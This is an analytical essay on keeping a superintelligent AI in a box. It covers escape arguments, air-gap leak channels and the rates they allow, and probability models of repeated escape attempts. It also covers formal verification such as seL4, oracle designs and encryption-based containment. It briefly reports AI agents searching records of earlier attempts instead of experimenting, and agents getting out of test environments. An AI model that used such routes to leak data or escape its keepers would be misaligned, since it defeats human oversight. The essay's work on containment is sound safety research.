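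Titotal begins the essay with pictures of an apple and some grass, and invites readers to deduce general relativity from them. Near the end, titotal reveals that both pictures were generated by computer programs that contain neither Newton's nor Einstein's theory of gravity.

The two writers are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky said that the AI would be considering general relativity, perhaps not as the leading hypothesis, but his critic, titotal, takes him to mean that the AI would think it fairly likely. They are closer on simpler laws. A summary in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message* claims only that a large team could infer something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from a frame or two. That is slightly too few, since it takes three positions to measure an acceleration and a fourth to check that it is constant, but titotal agrees that a few more frames would be enough.

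After thinking of the right hypothesis, the AI must still either test it or be confident enough to risk an escape attempt based on it.

People in Yudkowsky's parable also rely on observation more than its moral suggests. After ten years of work on the aliens' first picture, they have two leading theories. The second picture refutes one, and the third forces a major revision of the other. They decide not to look for bugs in the simulation in case they accidentally shut themselves down. Once they have access to the aliens' network, they read the aliens' physics papers and learn from experiments the aliens have already done.

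### Combinatorial explosion

Other sceptics argue more generally that intelligence can't make up for missing data. They imagine an immortal man who spends a million years in a cave trying to design a working atomic bomb. They say he would fail however clever he was, because too many possible worlds are consistent with what he can see from the cave, and he can't do the experiments needed to find out which one he lives in.

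An AI may be unable to use an existing flaw because of combinatorial explosion, the very fast growth in the number of possibilities as unknown facts combine. Suppose an escape plan depends on 20 yes-or-no facts, and the AI has no idea about any of them. There are 2^20 possible combinations, so a fixed plan that suits only one has about a one-in-a-million chance of working. But if the AI can check each fact safely, it needs only 20 observations to find the right combination.

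The usual reply is that a boxed AI would not be like the man in the cave, because its developers would probably have trained it on much of what people have written, including a great deal about computers and how they fail. If a plan depends on 20 facts and the AI has an independent 99 percent chance of being right about each, the plan has an 82 percent chance of working. If the chance for each fact is 95 percent, the plan's chance falls to 36 percent. The AI could also look for a plan that would work in many of the situations it might be in.

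This is a good reply where general knowledge is enough, but it is weaker for local facts, such as which version of a program the box runs, who is on duty and how quickly they respond to an alarm. The AI may have no way to learn these facts without looking.

Decoding an unfamiliar message can take people a long time even when they have all the data. The European Space Agency's *Alien signal decoded* (2024) describes an art project in which one of the agency's spacecraft sent a simulated alien message from Mars. A community of 5,000 volunteers extracted the message from the radio data in ten days, but a father and daughter took about a year to decode it as a picture of five amino acids, and its meaning is still unresolved. This is only weak evidence about a superintelligence, which could be far better at such puzzles.

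ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) is more relevant because it tested AI. ARIA, a British research funding agency, put AI models in five simulated worlds, each with about five laws unlike those on Earth. The models could run experiments with simulated instruments, and ARIA counted each model's best result from three runs of up to 24 hours. GPT-5.5 found all five laws of the chemistry world, and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Neither model found more than three laws in the ecology, physics or genetics world.

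AI can discover laws it has never seen, but in this test it missed many of them even though it could run experiments. Scores had risen sharply over the previous six months, so we can infer little from the missed laws about what later models can do.

In some early runs, the agents looked for the answers in records of previous attempts instead of doing new experiments, until ARIA cut off their access. Keepers should expect a boxed AI to search anything left within its reach, since a forgotten log might contain the local facts that the AI could not deduce.

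### Rehearsals, walls and guards

An ordinary hacker can often build a copy of the target and fail on it many times in private. A boxed AI can do this only if it has enough computing power and knows its box well enough to copy it. If the box runs popular software, the AI may know that software thoroughly. Custom software would be harder to practice on, but fewer people would have tested it, so it might contain more flaws.

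Sceptics about escape often compare the box to a prison. Prisoners may be cleverer than their guards and often outnumber them, but simple walls still hold most of them, because cleverness doesn't make a wall any thinner. A prisoner may know exactly where the wall is weak but have no tools, nowhere private to practise and no time unwatched. An AI's keepers could also use other machines as guards and test each part of the box separately before putting anything dangerous inside.

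Defenders of the escape argument answer by asking how well the first prison worked. Today's prisons benefit from long experience of escapes, guards know roughly what a human prisoner can do, and the police can catch many who get out. The first box for a superintelligence would be built without such experience, and it might be impossible to recapture an AI that had copied itself elsewhere.

These are strong replies to anyone who uses the low rate of prison escapes to estimate how likely an AI is to escape its box. But the point about walls still holds for simple physical barriers, such as a missing cable. It is much less reassuring about software with millions of lines of code, which has many more places for a mistake.

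### What a leaking computer can send

An air gap is a barrier of this simple physical kind, but researchers have found ways to get information across it. *Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024) surveys experiments in which disconnected computers leaked data through radio waves, sound, light, heat and vibration. The attacker needs hostile software on the computer and a suitable receiver nearby. Guri considers getting data out harder than getting into the network.

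These channels are slow. Guri (2024) reports in *RAMBO* a radio leak of 1,000 bits a second at up to three metres, with 2 to 4 percent of the bits wrong at three metres. At about 100 bits a second, the signal was readable without errors at seven metres. He concludes that the method suits relatively brief information.

Signals can also travel inwards. *Talking to the Airgap* (2025) tested 14 devices that had no radio receiver and found that all of them responded to radio signals. Three could receive data without errors at 1,000 bits a second, but the attacker's code had to be running on them already.

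A boxed AI is already inside the machine, so if it can run its own code there, it skips what may be a spy's hardest step, getting in. But it can't bring a receiver, as a spy can, so it depends on someone else having put a usable one nearby. Its operators can make that less likely by keeping phones and other electronics out of the room.

Suppose the AI's files take up one terabyte, which is 8 trillion bits. At 1,000 bits a second, copying them would take 8 billion seconds, or about 250 years. A 10-kilobyte message, enough for a few pages of text, would take 80 seconds. The table compares these rates with an ordinary network connection.

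| Amount of data | 100 bits a second | 1,000 bits a second | 1 billion bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kilobytes | 13 minutes | 80 seconds | less than a millisecond |
| 1 megabyte | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 8 milliseconds |
| 1 gigabyte | 2.5 years | 93 days | 8 seconds |
| 1 terabyte | 2,500 years | 250 years | 2.2 hours |

Errors make the slow channels even slower. If 3 percent of the bits are wrong at random, information theory limits the reliable rate to about 81 percent of the raw rate, so a transfer that would have taken 250 years takes more than 300. Compressing the files would help, but to send the full terabyte in one year, the AI would need a reliable rate of about 250,000 bits a second.

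The measured rates are strong evidence that an AI of this size could not copy itself out through such a leak during a test of ordinary length. The AI could still easily send a short message, such as a password or an offer of money, but this would help it escape only if somebody outside received the message and acted on it.

The arithmetic also leaves out data that the keepers carry out themselves. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) points out that an inspector who checks an air-gapped computer for live connections will correctly find none. The inspector should instead count every way that storage devices ever cross the gap. A portable drive can carry a terabyte in one trip, but the keepers decide when these devices cross, so they can make transfers rare and inspect each one.

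### The multiple-stage fallacy

As an invented example, suppose a flaw exists and the AI has a 50 percent chance of being able to reach it. If it can, it has a 40 percent chance of discovering the flaw, and then a 30 percent chance of making it work without rehearsal. The last two conditions, that the attempt goes unnoticed and that the route has enough capacity, each have a 50 percent chance of being met. Multiplying the five probabilities gives only a 1.5 percent chance that the flaw is usable, even though none of them looks extreme. These figures would be too low for some real boxes, since AI agents got out of their test environments in 2026.

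In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky warns against this style of reasoning. His main example is statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of whether Donald Trump would win the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass and gave him at best a 50 percent chance at each, or about 2 percent overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at about 75 percent.

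Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* allows that a low forecast of Trump's chances may have been reasonable in 2015. The more likely mistake was to estimate the probabilities of the later stages without considering what his success in the earlier ones would reveal. People also overlook other ways of reaching a later stage, and they avoid extreme probabilities. Someone who never gives a stage more than a 90 percent chance can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

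The keepers could make the same mistake about a boxed AI's abilities. Suppose they think the AI is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that a strong AI has a 90 percent chance of meeting each of the five conditions, while a weak one has a 10 percent chance. Each condition taken separately has a 50 percent chance of being met, and multiplying the five chances together gives about 3 percent. The correct answer is almost 30 percent, because there is a 50 percent chance that the AI is strong, and a strong AI has a 59 percent chance (0.9^5) of meeting all five. An AI that has met one condition is probably strong, so its chance of meeting the next is 82 percent rather than 50.

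Some readers of Yudkowsky's post objected to the word "fallacy" because it makes any estimate in stages sound mistaken. One recalled, anecdotally, that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used such estimates all the time. The objection is correct, since multiplying conditional probabilities is valid and Yudkowsky's list describes ways of choosing the wrong ones. A long list of possible routes can just as easily mislead by making escape seem too likely.

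### An AI that tries again

Neglecting alternatives matters especially for boxes, because a capable AI that fails at one step can try another way. If a box has 50 flaws, each with an independent 1.5 percent chance of being usable, there is a 53 percent chance that at least one is usable.

But attempts can be costly to the AI. Suppose each attempt leads to an escape with probability p, or to an alarm that makes the keepers shut the AI down with probability a. Otherwise it fails silently, and the AI can try again. If the attempts are independent and the AI never runs out of ideas, then:

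P(it eventually escapes) = p / (p + a)

If p is 1.5 percent and a is 15 percent, the AI has about a 9 percent chance of escaping before an alarm stops it. If a is also 1.5 percent, the chance is 50 percent. If failed attempts never cause an alarm, the AI is certain to get out eventually. In this model, doubling the chance of an alarm on each attempt lowers the AI's overall chance of escape exactly as much as halving its chance of success on each attempt.

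A patient AI could do better by waiting for a good opportunity. If it found a plan with a 50 percent chance of success and a 10 percent chance of an alarm, and could repeat the plan after any failure that raised no alarm, its chance of eventually escaping would be 83 percent. To recognise such a plan, it would need to know a lot about its box and keepers.

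## What can and cannot be proved about a box

So far, the chance that a box is sound has been a guess. A mathematical proof might give a firmer answer. Some researchers argue that the theory of computation rules out containing a superintelligence at all. Others want to build a box and prove that nothing inside can get out.

### The proof that no test can detect every harmful program

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that total containment is impossible in principle. The proof uses the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly in every case. Roughly, if such a program existed, somebody could write another program that looked up the prediction about itself and did the opposite.

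They treat a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as its input and acts on the world according to its output. The machine is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and otherwise lets it act. Such a strategy needs a test, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and is always right about whether running R on D will harm anyone. The proof that no such test exists has five steps:

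1. Suppose that the test does exist.
2. Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program called HaltHarm. It runs T on I and, if T stops, goes on to run HarmHumans, a routine that is certain to harm people.
3. If T stops, HaltHarm does harm. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful routine and hurts nobody.
4. So anyone who applied the test to HaltHarm would learn whether T stops.
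5. This works for every T and I, so the test would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that impossible, so the test cannot exist.

The reasoning is valid, and it applies to more than harm. Rice's theorem, from 1953, covers any property of what a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. For example, anyone can check whether a program contains an instruction for using the network.

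### One box for one program

The theorem rules out a single test that gives the right answer for every program. The AI's keepers need much less than that, because they have only one AI to contain and can refuse to run anything they cannot verify.

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that, at best, people must accept a small but positive error rate when deciding whether a machine is harmful. But the theorem does not require the dangerous kind of error, which is accepting a harmful program. A test that rejects every program never makes that error. A more useful test would accept some safe programs and reject everything doubtful. It would have to reject infinitely many safe programs by mistake, since otherwise a programmer could correct it with a finite list of exceptions and so solve the halting problem. Keepers can tolerate these mistakes if the test accepts one program that does what they need.

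A specific argument can also settle an individual case. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of containment with busy beavers, the simple programs of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping. No general method can identify them all. When the paper appeared, the case of programs with five internal states was still open because nobody knew whether about 40 of them ever stopped. An online collaboration settled it in 2024.

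A deeper problem with applying the theorem to boxes is that its proof that containment is impossible assumes a program can run in perfect isolation. The program T in the proof can be any program, including a superintelligent one, and the proof requires T to be harmless while it runs. The reason given for assuming this is that a Turing machine, the idealised computer of the theory, "is isolated from the external world". Real computers are not isolated in this way, so the assumption is no evidence that boxes work. But it shows that the theorem is about predicting what a program will do, whereas a box is meant to contain a program without any such prediction.

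The theorem matters more when the keepers consider letting the AI out or acting on its advice, because they then have to predict the consequences. Alfonseca and colleagues add that formal verification, which checks programs by mathematical proof, works only for restricted classes of programs, while a superintelligence would be a general program with the whole world as its input. This is a good objection to trying to prove that the AI itself is harmless, but a much weaker objection to a proof about the walls of the box.

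### Finite machines and AI that rewrites itself

Turing's theorem concerns machines with unlimited memory, but every real computer has finite memory. A closed computer with n bits of memory has 2^n possible states. If it runs for more than 2^n steps without stopping, it must have repeated a state, so it will loop forever. In principle, someone could therefore decide whether any program on that computer stops.

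In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) grants that an exhaustive search can certify one fixed, finite system, but uses Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem to argue that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite systems. The theorem's proof describes a computer's run as a finite grid that records the memory at each step. A complete grid exists only if the computer stops, so an algorithm that could check a claim across all finite grids would solve the halting problem.

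He points out that even for one system, the search may take too long to finish. Chess has only about 10^44 positions, and no computer could examine them all. He concludes that no verifier can be sound (never certifying an unsafe system), complete (certifying every safe system) and fast at once.

The same answer applies to this result. Keepers need a certificate only for the hardware they own, and they can give up completeness by refusing systems they cannot check. An exhaustive search may also be unnecessary. In chess, we can prove that a player with only a king cannot give checkmate without examining 10^44 positions. Gumbau Mezquita's difficulty result applies to the worst case, and he acknowledges that many specifications are easier. The designer of a box can choose a design that is easy to reason about.

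He also considers an AI that rewrites its own code, and proves that no general algorithm can determine in advance whether a certified property will survive the next change. This is a serious obstacle to certifying the AI once and then leaving it to improve itself. A proof about the box avoids this obstacle if it covers every program that could run inside, including any rewritten version of the AI, and if the AI cannot rewrite the box.

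Another of Gumbau Mezquita's theorems concerns a verifier that checks a finite number of cases and approves any system that behaves well in all of them. Some system will behave well in those cases and badly in all others, and the verifier will approve it. Keepers should therefore be wary of releasing an AI just because it behaved well in the box. But Gumbau Mezquita goes too far when he infers that any verifier that finishes can cover only a finite part of a system's behaviour. A short proof that doubling a whole number gives an even number covers infinitely many cases without trying any of them.

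He lists boxing among several strategies that fall outside his theorems because they sacrifice something. Boxing sacrifices much of what the AI can do, but that drawback doesn't prove that boxes fail.

### What people have proved about seL4

The best evidence that people can prove something useful about a box comes from seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the processor and keeps other programs apart. Heiser (2026) writes in *seL4* that mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, and that a rule of thumb gives one to three bugs per thousand lines. seL4 has only 10,000 to 12,000 lines, because its designers moved everything they could out of the kernel.

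The seL4 kernel's developers wrote down in formal logic exactly what the kernel should do. They then proved, in steps that a computer checked, that the code does this and nothing else. They finished the proof on 29 July 2009. Verifying 8,500 lines of code took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Further proofs showed that the machine code does what the original code does, so nobody has to trust the compiler that translates one into the other.

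For a keeper, the most relevant proofs are about security. seL4's developers proved that, if the system is set up correctly, a program running on the kernel cannot, without authorisation, change data, interfere with other programs' resources or learn their information. This is useful to a keeper because it holds for any program, however clever or hostile, so the keeper does not have to predict what the program will try. Not every version of the kernel has all of these proofs.

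It also has assumptions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* includes the following:

- About 340 lines of hand-written low-level code, in the version for ARM processors, are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel leave it in the right initial state.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- Devices that can access memory directly, without going through the processor, are absent or behave properly.
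- For the proof that secrets do not leak, the model includes every relevant channel. The developers know that this is false, because the proof does not cover timing.

The kernel's record fits this division between what its developers proved and what they assumed. They report no functional defects in the verified code in more than 15 years of use. In that time, they found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware. The release notes of seL4 (2026) describe two more flaws that affected verified versions, one of which could crash the whole system. Both were in operations that the proof assumes are correct.

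This is strong evidence that the proof works, because the same people wrote both kinds of code and used them in the same systems. Independent researchers found something similar with CompCert, a compiler that also has a correctness proof. They spent about six years of processor time looking for cases where it produced wrong code and found none in its latest version, though they found such errors in every other compiler they tested.

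The evidence from the seL4 kernel is weaker when the box holds a superintelligence. No attacker much smarter than people has ever tried to break seL4. The current proofs also apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core, which is too little for advanced AI. Graphics chips normally access memory directly, so the proofs rely on an assumption about them. Even if the kernel is sound, the whole system may not be. Anjana Rajan observes in the abstract of a talk for the 2026 seL4 Summit that each component may behave exactly as proven while the whole remains unpredictable.

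### Tegmark and Omohundro's programme

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes extending this kind of proof to everything that a dangerous AI might use. Software would carry a proof that it meets a specification, and processors would not run software without one. Similar checks would govern laboratories, drones and the factories that make AI chips. The rationale is that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible.

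People could not write all the proofs that a very large system would need. Heiser reports that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. At the original rate, a specification a thousand times the size of seL4's would take about 11 million person-years to verify. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want AI to write both the code and the proofs, while people keep control of the specification and the proof checker. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is very hard, and one existing checker has only about 300 lines of code.

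The AI that writes the code is a separate problem. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that verified programs generally won't be neural networks, whose inner workings are too messy for easy proofs. They hope neural networks will discover useful methods, which AI will then turn into ordinary, verifiable code. But they raise the concern that an AI may need to be at least as capable as a person to explain its own knowledge in this way. If so, developers would have to build the dangerous system before they could replace it, and contain it in the meantime. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) conjectures more hopefully that a neural network can export a larger share of its knowledge as it becomes more intelligent.

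Tegmark and Omohundro also claim that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. They base this on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which every statement true in all models of a theory has a proof. The claim is correct in principle for a fully specified, finite machine. But the only proof may be an exhaustive search that no computer could finish, so failing to find a proof does not show that the box has an escape route.

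### Proofs written by AI

AI has become much better at this work. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested whether language models could write both a program and its proof from a formal specification. They succeeded on 82 percent of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44 percent in a verification system for Rust, and 27 percent in Lean, which mathematicians also use. On an easier test that required only the missing proof, the best score by a single model had risen from 68 percent in June 2024 to 89 percent.

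Real systems were harder to prove things about. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) gives an example from March in which language models failed to prove a representative theorem about seL4, even after several attempts to correct their errors.

By October 2026, Anthropic's model Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years, according to the company's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, 2026), more than a hundred times the length of seL4's proofs in 2009. Line counts are a poor measure of quality, and security properties are usually easier to prove than complete correctness. Still, the effort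 of writing proofs no longer seems a decisive objection to verifying a large box.

A proof's usefulness may be limited by how well people understand the theorem. In *BP*, Murray and van Oorschot (2018) report that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to teach it. If the keepers misunderstand the specification, an AI can give them a valid proof of something other than what they meant to check.

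The proof checker also needs protection from the AI. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that AI agents are very good at finding flaws in software, including Lean's checker. Lean now comes with several other checkers, one of which Claude wrote and proved consistent. The remaining errors could be in the compiler and supporting software used to build that checker, so a colleague produced a matching version in another language. The two versions are very unlikely to have the same error. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) treats a successful check as an important signal, but recommends further tests when AI wrote the code.

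### Rowhammer and the model of the machine

Even if the specification is right and the proof contains no mistake, the proof is about a mathematical model of the machine. A security theorem has the form "if these assumptions hold, no program can do X", and an engineer has to find out whether the assumptions hold for the actual computer.

Rowhammer is a well-known example. In some memory chips, heavy use of certain cells can change the contents of neighbouring cells. A typical proof assumes that a memory cell changes only when something writes to it. Murray and van Oorschot explain that a Rowhammer attack on a verified system does not refute the theorem, because the theorem covers only machines whose memory behaves as assumed. The attack shows that the attacked computer's memory does not behave that way, and its owner may still lose the data.

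A model can also be incomplete. In November 2012, seL4's developers completed a proof that the kernel prevents certain unwanted flows of information. They warned that the proof did not rule out hidden channels in parts of the processor that the kernel never reads. Within a month of when they wrote this, Anna Lyons found such a channel on the same type of processor for which they had verified the kernel. A small piece of the processor's state was missing from the model. The developers then used further proofs to look for other omissions.

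A proof can establish that none of the channels in a model leaks, but not that the model includes every channel. Lampson had the same problem with his list of channels in 1973.

### Pushing the proof down into physics

Engineers can replace some assumptions with further proofs. The seL4 project once assumed that the compiler was correct and later proved that its output was. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a complete program in machine code for x86, a common type of processor, which also removes the need to trust a compiler. The next assumption is that the processor carries out instructions as its manual describes. A manufacturer could try to prove this about the circuit design, but would then have to assume that the circuits behave like ideal switches.

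At this level, the proof must cover physical devices. Tegmark and Omohundro propose treating these devices as approximate computations, and they name bounding the errors in this approximation as an open problem. The bounds would have to be extremely tight. Suppose a computer performs 10^15 operations a second, each with a 1 in 10^20 chance of going wrong. It would still make about 300 errors a year. Keeping the chance of any error in a year to 1 percent would require an error rate of about 3 in 10^25 per operation. These figures assume that errors are random, but a hostile program might look for operations that cause them.

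Assumptions about the particular box are probably weaker than assumptions about physical laws, many of which physicists have tested extremely well. The factory may have departed from the design, somebody may have swapped a part, or a visitor may have plugged in a cable. Nobody can rule these out from the laws of physics alone, so someone has to inspect the box. Even if the AI ran entirely on encrypted data, the box's security would depend on how its keepers stored the key.

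The developers of seL4 accept that some basic assumptions about the physical world will always remain. The same is true of bridges and aircraft, which engineers trust without calling them proved.

### Whether a proof removes doubt or only moves it

Murray and van Oorschot quote the view that a formal guarantee "concentrates [remaining] doubt on the assumptions". The guarantee also removes some doubt, so it does more than move doubt elsewhere.

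Let c be the probability that the code contains no flaw that opens an escape route, and let a be the probability that all other assumptions hold. Suppose these are independent and any failure opens a route. Without a proof, the probability that the box is sound is c × a. A valid proof about the code raises c to 1, so the probability rises to a. The chance that the proof is wrong would lower this figure.

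The rule of thumb about bugs gives a rough estimate of c. A kernel of 10,000 lines would have 10 to 30 bugs. If one bug in a hundred opened a route, the expected number of routes would be 0.1 to 0.3, and the chance of none would be between 74 and 90 percent. An ordinary system of 20 million lines would have at least 20,000 bugs and 200 expected routes, so its c would be practically zero. The one-in-a-hundred figure is invented, but the contrast would remain even if the figure changed a lot. The table uses invented values of both c and a.

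| Box | c without a proof | a | Chance of soundness without a proof | Chance with a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large system, fairly reliable assumptions | 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 50% |
| Small kernel, fairly reliable assumptions | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Small kernel, unreliable assumptions | 80% | 10% | 8% | 10% |

A proof helps most when the code is large and the assumptions are good. When the code is already small and simple, the keepers may gain more by improving the hardware or reducing the number of people with access. A proof also gives the keepers less to check, since they may be able to check a few dozen assumptions when they can't realistically check every line of a large program for mistakes.

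An assumption that has held for years in ordinary use may fail when an intelligent program tries to break it, so a low rate of past faults is not a safe estimate of 1 − a. Keepers should ask whether the AI could make each assumption false from inside the box. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory and invalidate a proof, but the AI cannot direct cosmic rays. Rowhammer can also flip bits, but it depends on how a program accesses memory, which the AI may control.

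## Boxes that let out only a few bits

The argument from a large space of actions doesn't work if the space is small, and a designer can make it small by letting so little out of the box that people can examine every possible output beforehand. The extreme case is the Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle, the benchmark behind the one-in-three estimate described earlier. It is named after the standard axioms of set theory, from which nearly all ordinary mathematics follows.

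### How Alice and Bob get down to one bit

The oracle comes from a dialogue between two invented characters. Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions. Bob, who works at MIRI, replies that limiting the AI also makes it less valuable, since an AI that could act might protect people from other AIs. If Alice means to ask it for the design of such an AI, she gains little safety by calling it an oracle. She then proposes one box after another:

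1. She puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robots and a single radio link for the answers. Bob points out that the radio waves leaving the chamber depend on currents in the circuits, which the AI affects by thinking.
2. She runs the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about the hardware. Bob says it could still manipulate the people who read its answers. Alice won't tell it about people either, but Bob thinks it could deduce a lot from its own code.
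3. She cuts the answer to a few bits. Bob objects that the AI could send more by choosing when to answer, so she fixes the time.
4. Bob asks what use a few bits would be. Alice would ask which of two policies is more likely to get the world out of danger from AI. Bob replies that a hostile AI could pick the policy that leads to another hostile AI, and that the two could cooperate without ever communicating.
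5. Alice chooses a theorem in advance. The AI gives its proof to a verifier, which outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if not. Thermite then destroys the verifier.

Bob agrees that this last system "might actually work", but says that it is now useless.

The fourth and fifth boxes can both give a one-bit answer. The AI can freely choose either policy, but it can get a 1 from a working verifier only if the theorem has a proof. It can still get a 0 by withholding a proof.

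### What a few bits can carry

A box that outputs k bits can send any one of 2^k messages. The table shows how long one person would need to vet them all, working nonstop at one minute per message.

| Bits | Possible messages | Time to vet them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 minutes |
| 5 | 32 | 32 minutes |
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 hours |
| 20 | about 1 million | 2 years |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 2,000 years |

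A box that lets out k bits can send at most 2^k different messages. If each message has at most a probability p of leading to an escape, the chance that any of them does is at most 2^k × p, so letting out fewer bits lowers the limit. With one bit and a p of one in a million, the limit is two in a million.

The AI's keepers have to vet what they would do with each message as well as the message itself. A "yes" is harmless if they asked whether a number is prime, but perhaps not if they asked whether to switch on a second AI. So they should ask a question only if they would be content to act on any of the possible answers.

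The keepers also have to count everything the AI can vary. If it may answer yes or no in any second of a ten-minute window, or stay silent, it has 1,201 possible messages, or slightly more than ten bits. The keepers can prevent this by reporting the result at a fixed time and treating silence as a no. Answers to a series of questions also add up. Twenty yes-or-no answers can form about a million different sequences, and if the keepers choose each question based on the last answer, the AI may be able to steer them. They could commit to a list of questions beforehand, but then they couldn't follow up on a surprising result.

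None of this covers heat, radio waves or other outputs that the designers did not intend.

### A list of safe answers, and answers nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes that the box's walls are perfect but that at least one possible answer would lead to the AI's release. It proposes two designs that would still be safe.

A low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a list of answers that its keepers have vetted, so it cannot give a dangerous answer that they left off the list. Keepers could also estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones, but nobody knows that length.

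The list can also fail when keepers combine answers. Suppose they have vetted all 32 possible 5-bit messages but need a 10-bit answer, so they ask two oracles for half each. The two halves can form 1,024 messages, and the oracles might each supply half of a dangerous one. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this arrangement safe only if the keepers can check the first half and settle its reward before they run the second oracle. A low-bandwidth oracle can also make its own answer come true. If it names the share that will rise most, investors may buy that share and push up its price.

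The counterfactual oracle can give longer answers because its rewards are meant to leave it no reason to manipulate anyone. It predicts some quantity F, such as a company's profit, and gives the answer o. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" occurs: nobody reads the answer, and an automatic system waits to see what F turns out to be and scores the prediction. Otherwise, the keepers shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then read its answer. The reward is:

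R = I × S(F, o)

Here I is 1 if the answer is erased and 0 otherwise. S is a score such as −(F − o)^2, which is highest on average when o is the expected value of F. The oracle gets no reward for persuading a reader to open the box, because the reward is zero whenever someone reads the answer. It does best by predicting what will happen if nobody sees its prediction.

An outcome can change when people see a prediction of it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, the profit became the sum of 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been and 60 percent of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero when its predictions were erased before anyone read them, but not when people read them.

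This design prevents escape through persuasion only if the AI cares about nothing but that reward, which developers would have to establish separately. An AI that secretly wanted something in the outside world could still gain by escaping. The AI must also be unable to tamper with the automatic judge. The low-bandwidth list has one advantage over this design, which is that a single answer from a properly vetted list is safe whatever the AI wants.

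### Running the AI on encrypted data

Both oracles need containment that already works. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano (2010) tried to build it from fully homomorphic encryption, which lets someone without the secret key run any computation on encrypted data (Gentry, *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*).

A toy version works for addition. A shopkeeper hides 5 by adding a secret 1,000, and 7 by adding a secret 2,000. An assistant adds 1,005 and 2,007 and returns 3,012, without learning the original numbers. The shopkeeper subtracts 3,000 to get the answer, 12.

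In Christiano's box, the computer runs the whole AI in encrypted form. The AI's output and the test it must pass are also encrypted. The keepers decrypt a single bit, which shows whether the output passed. Without the key, nobody can feasibly tell an encrypted run of the AI from an encrypted run of a harmless program. If the AI could affect the world in a way that anyone could detect by computation, that effect would distinguish the two runs and so break the encryption.

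This would close the route through radio waves that worried Bob, as well as routes through heat and every other side effect of the computation. The designers would not need to list these side effects, which is a great advantage over Lampson's approach. But the encryption relies on the unproved assumption that a certain mathematical problem is too hard to solve. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* (2023) explores schemes that avoid such assumptions, but they work only on quantum computers. The machine that uses the key may also leak it through radiation, as Christiano acknowledged.

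The main practical objection is the computational overhead. *FHE can't save us* (2024) puts it at between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times ordinary computation, so an hour of thinking would take between six weeks and 114 years.

The test is another weak point. Christiano imagined asking the AI to design a provably friendly AI, which the keepers would then run, decrypting its output. Yudkowsky replied that people were very unlikely to be able to verify a mind built by a hostile superintelligence before they could build a friendly one themselves. If the test were wrong, the encryption would protect nobody. A proof of a fixed theorem is much easier to test than the design of a mind.

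### Getting a whole proof out through one bit

A valid proof can still be dangerous to read, because a theorem usually has many proofs and the AI could choose one that contains a message to the reader. In Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), keepers get a proof out without letting the AI choose it. They put each question to a fresh AI. First they ask whether it can find a proof of a given length, and increase the length until one succeeds. Then they work out the proof one bit at a time, asking whether there is a proof of that length that begins with the bits found so far followed by a 0. They reward an AI if the filter accepts its proof and destroy the AI if not. The result should be the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs the AIs can find.

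This takes up to two questions for each bit of the proof. Christiano described a faster method that needs only about 80 questions for a proof a trillion bits long. However, its last step lets a whole message through, so the method depends on there being only one message that fits the conditions.

One commenter objected that Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes an unhackable filter impossible. Others correctly replied that the theorem is about statements that have no proof in a given system, whereas a checker only has to check the proof it is given.

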